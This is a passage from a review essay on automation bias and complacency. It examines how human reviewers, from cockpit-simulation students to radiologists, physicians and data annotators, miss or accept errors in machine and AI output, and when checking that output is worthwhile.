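where *r* is the aid's reliability as a fraction. Setting *d* to zero gives a crossover at 65 per cent. The 95 per cent interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in effect size. The two estimates also share nine studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 20 to 23 per cent failure rate at which the aid would have stopped helping Skitka's students corresponds to a reliability of 77 to 80 per cent, somewhat above both estimates.

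The data listed by Rein and colleagues suggest a reason for the wide spread. In 19 of the comparisons, participants had only one task, and in all 19 they did better with the aid, even when it was just 67 per cent reliable. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid measured a lower-priority task that they performed alongside others. Those nine come from just two studies with overlapping authors, and some of the aids in them were less reliable than any in the single-task studies. Still, the attentional explanation predicts this pattern, because people who are busy with other tasks have less time to check a poor aid and are therefore less likely to notice and ignore its bad advice.

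In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable in one experiment. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, but the 60 per cent reliable aid did not. This is consistent with a threshold between 60 and 85 per cent, but does not locate one.

In these analyses, "reliability" means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those in which nothing was wrong and the aid correctly gave no alert. Because targets were rare, one aid in Rein's list was 95 per cent reliable even though it caught only 40 per cent of them. A manager who compared that 95 per cent with the 70 per cent threshold would be wrongly reassured.

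### When nearly every item is correct

Most aids that organisations adopt are well above 70 per cent reliable, and they cause the opposite problem. A reviewer might check machine-written drafts, one in 200 of which contains a serious error. If a proper check against the source documents takes five minutes and never misses an error, the reviewer will spend on average 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for each error found. Few people will keep that up while other work is waiting, and few managers will pay for it without questioning how the reviewer's time is spent.

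The reviewer's performance is also hard to judge, because a week of 200 drafts would contain only one error on average. It could take months to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors from one who catches 30 per cent.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find.

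Some of those misses may have come from pressing the wrong key. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, the effect largely disappeared. Participants had got into a rhythm of pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. A reviewer who approves drafts with a single click could make the same error, and an undo button would be a simple precaution.

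Radiologists take longer over each case, so a slip of the hand is a less plausible explanation for their misses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, mixed a set of mammograms into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the set. They missed 12 per cent when they read the same set in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

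These findings seem to conflict with the near-perfect monitoring that Parasuraman and colleagues found when people had only one task, but the failures in that experiment were frequent and easy to see. Taking away a reviewer's other duties should reduce complacency, but errors would be as rare as before, and the reviewer may still miss some. Planting known errors in the queue would make errors more common but would add work.

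The percentages from the picture and mammogram studies do not apply directly to written work. Rare errors are probably harder to catch in text, because a tool in a picture is visible, while a false sentence in a fluent summary may look exactly like a true one until the reviewer opens the source.

A more accurate machine can still be the better choice even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and the reviewer, seeing so few errors, goes from catching 80 per cent of them to catching 40 per cent. The share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But a manager who assumed that the reviewer would still catch 80 per cent would expect 0.2 per cent, a third of the actual share.

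## Why reviewers accept wrong output: skipped checks and failed checks

Inattention over a long shift explains fairly well why someone misses a fault when no alarm goes off. It explains less well why someone follows wrong advice, because the advice draws attention to the case that needs checking. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew which engine the message concerned and which other indicators they could have checked it against.

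### Effort, authority and responsibility

Mosier and Skitka included one cause, effort, in their definition of automation bias. Working out an answer is tiring, and the aid has already given one. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on how aid reliability and task difficulty affect decisions, people often choose to rely on a flawed aid to save mental resources for other work.

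A reviewer may also treat the machine as an authority. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper, describes a game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players judged from a stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44 per cent of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

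Jovchevski and colleagues note that belief in the machine's superiority strongly predicted commission errors in some of Skitka's early work, where all the relevant data were easy to see. The link was weak in a study from 2000. Skitka's group thought that effort and vigilance matter much more when people have to look for the evidence.

The remaining possible explanation is shared responsibility. People often try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which participants had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A machine might have the same effect as a colleague. In Skitka's first student experiment, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But the students answered after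 the session, so some may have been describing how they had worked rather than a belief that led them to work that way.

Concern about responsibility can lead people to use a tool even when they don't trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because the tools made a decision less risky for them personally and professionally. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the incentive comes from the institution. A study that measured only how often judges agreed with the tool could not distinguish this incentive from automation bias.

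### Whether operators looked at the evidence

These causes explain why a reviewer might rely on a machine, but not where the review fails. The reviewer may never have looked at the contrary evidence, may have looked at it without taking it in, or may have given it too little weight. All three lead to the same error, but requiring reviewers to open the source document would help only with the first, a skipped check.

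Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found a way to detect skipped checks. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system that runs by itself until something fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An aid then names the fault, and the operator decides whether to accept its diagnosis. The researchers compared the information an operator would need to confirm each diagnosis with the information the operator had opened.

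In that study, 21 per cent of operators followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another AutoCAMS study from the same year, 75 per cent did (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Operators who followed the diagnosis had generally not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who checked it fully followed it. At this point, skipped checks looked like the main problem.

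Manzey and colleagues then ran two larger experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students each spent two sessions of four and a half hours on the task. Fourteen worked without an aid. The others, in groups of 14, had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the right actions, or one that also carried out those actions once the student agreed. All the students had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work. The experimenters told the aided students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then showed for ten seconds, so the researchers could log everything each student opened.

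The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then got one wrong. Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so its difficulty can't account for most of the errors. Aided students still made fewer errors overall, averaging about 0.4 wrong diagnoses across all 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 for unaided students. They diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, while the unaided group got 91 per cent right.

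Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not finished checking it, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error did not open a significantly larger share of the necessary readings than those who missed it. The kind of aid also made no significant difference to these errors, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out an effect.

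### Looking without seeing

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who would later miss its error took about as long as those who would catch it. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

Weighing a contradiction and deciding to side with the aid should also take extra time. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that these students had looked at the readings without seeing the conflict, a form of inattentional blindness. The timing alone does not prove this, because a student who saw the conflict and instantly decided that the aid must be right would have taken the same amount of time.

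In the second experiment, 88 other students worked with the aid that carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked the student which readings they had opened and what the critical ones had shown.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and nine of them had never seen the aid fail. Six had checked it incompletely. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. The last student could report all the contradictory evidence but had followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

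By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings. This supports the idea of looking without seeing, although a surprising number is easier to remember than an expected one. The three students who reported a normal flow may also have seen the low figure and then misremembered it as one that fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted. Mosier's pilots similarly "remembered" signs of a fire. The researchers asked the students immediately, which left little time for memories to change, but their evidence on what happens after a complete check comes from just five people.

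### When people already have the evidence

If people discount evidence because it comes from a gauge and the machine disagrees, they should also discount it when someone hands it to them. Skitka tested this in three studies using written scenarios that stated how reliable the machine and the gauges were.

In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft and hearing a loud bang. A computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. Skitka set the reliability of each source at 90, 80 or 50 per cent and put the nearest airport either close by or far away, which gave 18 combinations, with one choice for each. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

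The average score was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favour the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that commission errors in her earlier experiments probably happened because people did not check other information, rather than because they checked and dismissed it.

Individual students' averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. These clusters could be two opposite biases that cancel out in an overall average near zero, but they may only reflect different ways that sensible students broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equally reliable in six. A student who always followed the better source and sided with the computer in every tie would score 6/18, or 0.33. Siding with the gauges in every tie would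 give −0.33.

Both sources in the aircraft study recommended action. In Skitka's earlier experiments, the aid had usually called for action while the gauges implied no action or a different one, so some students might have followed the aid because they preferred to act. In her second written study, 69 students decided whether to stop a car when only one source indicated engine trouble. In the third, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating, with both sources described as either 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither group favoured the computer overall, with average scores of −0.01 and 0.04.

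Both groups leaned towards action. In the reactor study, students chose the shutdown 68 per cent of the time when the computer recommended it and 69 per cent when the gauges did (converted from averages of 0.36 and −0.38). The preference was stronger when a missed fault could release radioactivity. In the car study, it appeared only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood.

Skitka described this as a bias, because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. It may have been good sense. Suppose a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time disagree. If the two make errors independently, and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

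(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The computer is probably wrong, but a 31 per cent chance of releasing radioactivity is a strong reason to cut off some people's electricity for a few hours. Reactors seldom overheat, so the real chance would be much lower, but the students had no figure for how often reactors overheat.

The written studies are good evidence that people can weigh contrary evidence fairly when they are shown it along with its reliability. But reviewers at work rarely know how reliable either source is, and they have to interrupt another task to check the other source.

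### A model based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model that attributes both mainly to people withdrawing attention from what the machine does. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the machine. Influences include workload, time pressure, who is accountable for the task, and whether the aid recommends a specific action or only helps with the analysis.

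Experience with a system should also affect how much people check its output. Manzey and colleagues proposed that each correct output raises trust and makes people put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, they get used to checking less and cut back further. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and its effect is stronger than that of a correct output.

Their second experiment confirmed only part of this. Students' trust fell sharply after one failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but those who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly even after their trust returned. Students did not become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, as had been expected. Six of the 44 students who received five correct diagnoses before a wrong final one accepted it, as did five of the 44 who received 20. Carelessness may take months to develop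 at a real job, and the longest sessions in this experiment lasted about two hours.

In the model, missing a problem and following bad advice are related failures, but wrong advice has an additional danger because it gives people an answer to copy. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two by studying the first failure of a decision aid after people had repeatedly seen it work correctly. They linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The first failure matters because people who have already seen an aid fail in one way may start to watch for that kind of failure, as Skitka's students had the chance to do.

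### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking less is not always a fault. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students learned to make nearly the same check with less work. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones.

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected to much of the research on complacency. A person who supervises a very reliable machine alongside other tasks should look at it only occasionally, so a missed failure does not show that they looked too seldom. To show that, a researcher must first work out how often a sensible person would have looked.

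Most definitions already include such a standard. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a complacency questionnaire, describes general agreement that complacency requires monitoring to fall below an appropriate rate and that this must lead to a failure in performance. In practice, researchers have often inferred complacency from whether or how quickly people detected a failure, which is the inference Moray and Inagaki objected to.

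The AutoCAMS researchers avoided it by comparing what people opened with what they needed to open. This was a fair standard in the experiment, because the instructions were to check every diagnosis. It only establishes what a complete check requires, however, and says nothing about whether a complete check is worth the time. For that, the reviewer has to compare costs. Checking an output is worthwhile when

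*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches an error, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose 2 per cent of an aid's outputs are wrong, a check takes five minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through takes 200 minutes to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, though changing one of these values can reverse that result.

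| Change to the example | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| 4% of outputs are wrong | 6.4 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| The check catches every error | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| An error costs 400 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| The check takes 3 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |

Even a perfect check would not be worth five minutes in the original example, so training reviewers to spot errors better could not justify the check. Looking at the output without seeing its errors is the worst option by this rule, because the reviewer spends the five minutes with almost no chance of catching anything.

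The answer also depends on whose loss counts. If a customer bears most of the 200 minutes and the reviewer bears all of the five, the reviewer has even less reason to check than the calculation suggests. An employer can easily mistake the skipped checks for automation bias and warn the reviewer about trusting computers, when the reviewer is responding to the incentives.

The average error rate can also mislead. Suppose one output in ten is difficult, with an 11 per cent error rate, and the rest have an error rate of 1 per cent. The overall rate is still 2 per cent. A five-minute check prevents an expected loss of 17.6 minutes on a difficult output but only 1.6 minutes on an easy one, so the reviewer should check only the difficult ones. For every 100 outputs, this takes 50 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 176 minutes. Checking everything would take 500 minutes and prevent an expected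 loss of 320.

Reviewers need an estimate of *p* to apply the rule, and they can only get it from checks. A reviewer who stopped checking when *p* was 2 per cent would not notice if it rose to 4 per cent, when checking would be worthwhile again. Some checks are therefore worth making to learn about the aid, even if they aren't worthwhile for the output under review alone.

### How difficult the check is

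*Verification complexity* is the amount of information and reasoning that a check requires. More complex checks take more time and effort, and reviewers may also be less likely to catch an error because there are more steps to get wrong.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when a diagnosis required only two readings, 93.1 per cent when it required three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to operate the system and watch how it responded. The drop for these most complex diagnoses was largest among students whose aid carried out repairs for them. Most of them still opened the readings but tended not to operate the system. They never had to do so after accepting a diagnosis, and apparently they stopped doing it beforehand too.

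One missing piece can make a check inconclusive, even when the percentages are as high as these. If every incomplete check lacked one of three readings, an average of 93.5 per cent would mean that about one check in five was incomplete.

The complexity of checking an aid's output may help explain why automation bias appears even when people have only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed evidence of it in single tasks such as looking for cancer in medical images and interpreting electrocardiograms. The failures in Parasuraman's single-task experiment were easy to see, but a doctor may need to study an image for some time to discover that the aid is wrong.

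Reviewers can fail to check output properly even when the task is simple. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyell and others in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the low-complexity cases, incorrect computer advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice. The researchers linked the commission errors partly to students looking up less of the information that could have contradicted the advice.

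Designers can make an output easier to check without making the aid more accurate. A machine-written summary that gives a page number for each claim takes much less time to verify than one that names only a 200-page report. Correcting an output takes separate effort, which researchers have varied in annotation work. Reviewers have to make that effort only if they find something wrong, so it can discourage them from looking closely.

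### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that skipping a check and overriding one's own judgement are different moral failures. They call it *weak automation bias* when someone follows a machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, and *strong automation bias* when someone knows of such evidence and follows the machine anyway. Weak automation bias can amount to negligence when the stakes are high. In strong automation bias, the person defers to the machine, treating its judgement as more credible than their own because it comes from the machine.

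On their account, evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory without unreasonable time or effort. So a hospital that gives a doctor 20 seconds per scan can't fairly blame the result on the doctor's automation bias.

Their main example of strong automation bias comes from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the result 29 times, but 38 times it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. The philosophers count those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, as automation bias.

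Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust means trusting a system more than its real abilities justify, however confident the user feels. They are responding to the objection that an expert who feels unsure may be right to defer to a machine with a good record. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy but isn't confident about it, and an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular work, but follows the rating anyway because the system has usually been right.

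The officer seems to be at fault, since he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The philosophers' argument is less convincing for the pathologists, because there they infer overtrust from a wrong outcome. Even well-judged trust sometimes leads to a bad result, and the 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones may have looked alike to the pathologists at the time. Whether they deferred too readily depends on what they could have known about the AI's weaknesses before they changed their minds.

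Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a machine reliably outperforms people at something people can't verify. They object to operators who follow a machine despite having the evidence to see that it is wrong. In their view, such operators compromise their own autonomy and, when the stakes are high, also fail in a duty to use human judgement.

The four AutoCAMS students fit neither category well, because they opened every reading but could not report what they had seen. They consulted the evidence, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense, and if they never noticed the contradiction, they can't have deferred to the aid in spite of it. A supervisor reading their click logs would have concluded that they had checked everything.

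## Professionals and annotators reviewing AI output

Students in the AutoCAMS experiments could settle any doubt about the aid by opening a few readings. A radiologist who doubts a program's opinion of an X-ray can only look at the X-ray again, relying on the same judgement the program was meant to support. Most people who review AI output are in the radiologist's position. The results of experiments with them also vary more than those of the cockpit studies. In some, people copied serious errors, while in others they ignored a machine that was more accurate than they were.

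### Cancers the program did not mark

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may show disease and leaves the decision to a person. A British trial tested one such program with 50 professional readers of breast X-rays. A standard analysis found no net effect on detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*.

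Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what happens when a computer-aided detection (CAD) program misses a cancer. An earlier trial had included only about 16 such cases, so they assembled X-rays of 60 patients, 30 with cancer. The program had missed the cancer in 20 of those 30, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Twenty readers from the earlier trial were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the program's output. On average, they recalled only 52 per cent of the patients with cancer for further tests.

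To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without the program's output. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest where the program had failed. Readers are usually reported to have detected 46 per cent of the unprompted cancers without the aid and 21 per cent with it.

The researchers had not originally planned the second study, so they could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. If radiologists are the better readers, this made the program look less harmful than it was. A bigger limitation is that the researchers deliberately disguised the program's decline. It missed 67 per cent of cancers in this study, up from about 30 per cent in the earlier trial. The result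 therefore shows what can happen when an aid gets worse and nobody tells its users.

The harm may have causes other than blind trust. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, reported that it could occur among readers who said they mistrusted the program. They suggested that readers lose search time dismissing the program's many false marks. A reader may also notice a doubtful shadow, wait to see whether the program marks it, and take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Telling that reader to look harder would not help, because they have already seen the shadow.

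*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes a more recent experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted the same 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors.

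Such losses are compatible with a large overall benefit. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers detect those cancers 32 percentage points less often, overall detection falls by 3.2 points. Detecting the other nine in ten 3.6 points more often would offset this.

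### Wrong advice and experience

A CAD mark only points to a location, but the advice in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave a full rating. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

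| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, more experienced reviewers did much better than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right.

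Both columns come from readings with advice, so the gap between them reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The gap overstates the harm if radiologists working alone would have scored below 80 per cent on these cases. BI-RADS has several categories, so a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients.

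### Doctors advised by a language model

Doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

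The physicians who received flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received good ones. The course may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Every group also worked with the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed suggestions were worse than none.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but a random draw decided whether the doctor could see them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer.

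The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations when the AI's advice was visible and 62.3 per cent when it was hidden. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if it was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. So about two-thirds of the apparent copying would probably have happened anyway, because the cases that misled the AI also misled the doctors. Without the hidden condition, the over-reliance rate would have appeared to be 56 per cent.

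The remaining 17 points may be an effect of the advice, but the study was too small to be sure. The odds of a match were 2.08 times as high with visible advice (95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). At the lower end, seeing the wrong suggestion would have made doctors slightly less likely to give it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, but the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

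### How explanations help and mislead

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, which should make errors easier to catch if the reasons include claims the reviewer can check. If the model bases a diagnosis on a ring of calcium around a cyst, a radiologist can look for the ring. But a model can write an equally fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. A reviewer who finds the text plausible may then feel they have already checked the answer.

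*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from the language model GPT-4. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 received no advice. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

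| Format | Accuracy of the model | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the table counts only the top diagnosis.

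Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis, since radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown only the diagnosis. The advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to arise because the model gave radiologists in the step-by-step group more right answers, and they were somewhat more willing to accept them.

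The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this left less data. The figure for wrong advice is also uncertain, because the step-by-step version was wrong on only four of the 20 patients.

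The result for the list is more striking because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, and a list should have encouraged them to do so. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The short justifications did not prevent this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), similarly reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

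The radiologists could also often tell that a diagnosis was wrong without knowing the right one. The step-by-step group overrode about 70 per cent of the model's errors, yet the model alone still scored higher than any group of radiologists. The radiologists had also rejected some right answers, and together these figures imply that at most about half of their overrides led to the right diagnosis.

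### Annotators who have to type the correction

*Annotators* label data, often for training or testing AI systems. They increasingly start from labels suggested by an AI, so an error they accept may end up in the next system's training data. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, many more than took part in any of the medical experiments.

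Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures but labeled them as coming from an AI. Beck and colleagues varied three things at random: whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

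People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right figure. They accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase in wrong suggestions accepted. A manager who read the abstract alone might drop the requirement to improve review, but get more false corrections.

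Reviewers who have to supply the right figure must look for it in the table, and may discover that the figure on the screen is already correct. That would reduce false corrections even if reviewers weren't trying to save effort, so laziness is probably not the whole explanation.

Neither the bonus nor the correctness of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus was £0.75, and only a tenth of participants could earn it, so this is weak evidence about incentives in a job. Early errors did have an effect on the AutoCAMS students, who kept checking more thoroughly after one early failure. But a wrong suggestion can only make reviewers more careful if they notice it is wrong.

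Some errors were much harder to notice than others. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77 per cent of those where the suggestion was a real figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 per cent when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

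The same lack of knowledge could also make people too suspicious. In one table, the suggestion was right, but only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Seeing why it was right required knowing about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A reviewer who can't judge an answer may wrongly accept or reject it, depending on how it looks.

### Sceptical annotators

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they caught more of the wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more of the right ones. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

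It would be a mistake to conclude that sceptics are generally better reviewers. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which is a very high error rate, and suspicion is bound to pay off when most suggestions deserve it. Suppose that, compared with an enthusiast, a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but also rejects 5 points more of the right ones. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the sceptic is more accurate only when

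10*q* > 5(1 − *q*),

which means when more than a third are wrong. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the enthusiast would make fewer mistakes overall. The sceptic might still be the better choice if accepting an error costs much more than rejecting a good answer.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions. People who missed the rule-based errors might have picked the same wrong figures on their own. The study is therefore better evidence about which reviewers miss errors, and which errors they miss, than about how many mistakes the AI's suggestions cause.

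### When people give AI too little weight

Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's estimates of the probability of disease and compared their judgements with what a perfectly rational reader would conclude. The estimates did not uniformly improve diagnosis. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent when they overlapped.

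Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is eight times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that result is independent of what the radiologist has already seen, the odds should rise to 8 to 4, a probability of 67 per cent. A radiologist who gives the AI's result half weight, multiplying the odds by √8 instead of 8, gets only 41 per cent.

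But the AI's output may be based mainly on the same shadow that made the radiologist suspect pneumonia. In that case, multiplying by eight counts the shadow twice, and the right answer is lower than 67 per cent. Radiologists who make both errors may adjust their estimates too much for some patients and too little for others. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct only the second problem. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to assign a case to the radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

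Doctors with a language model can fall short in the same way. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, and the confidence interval ruled out a large benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

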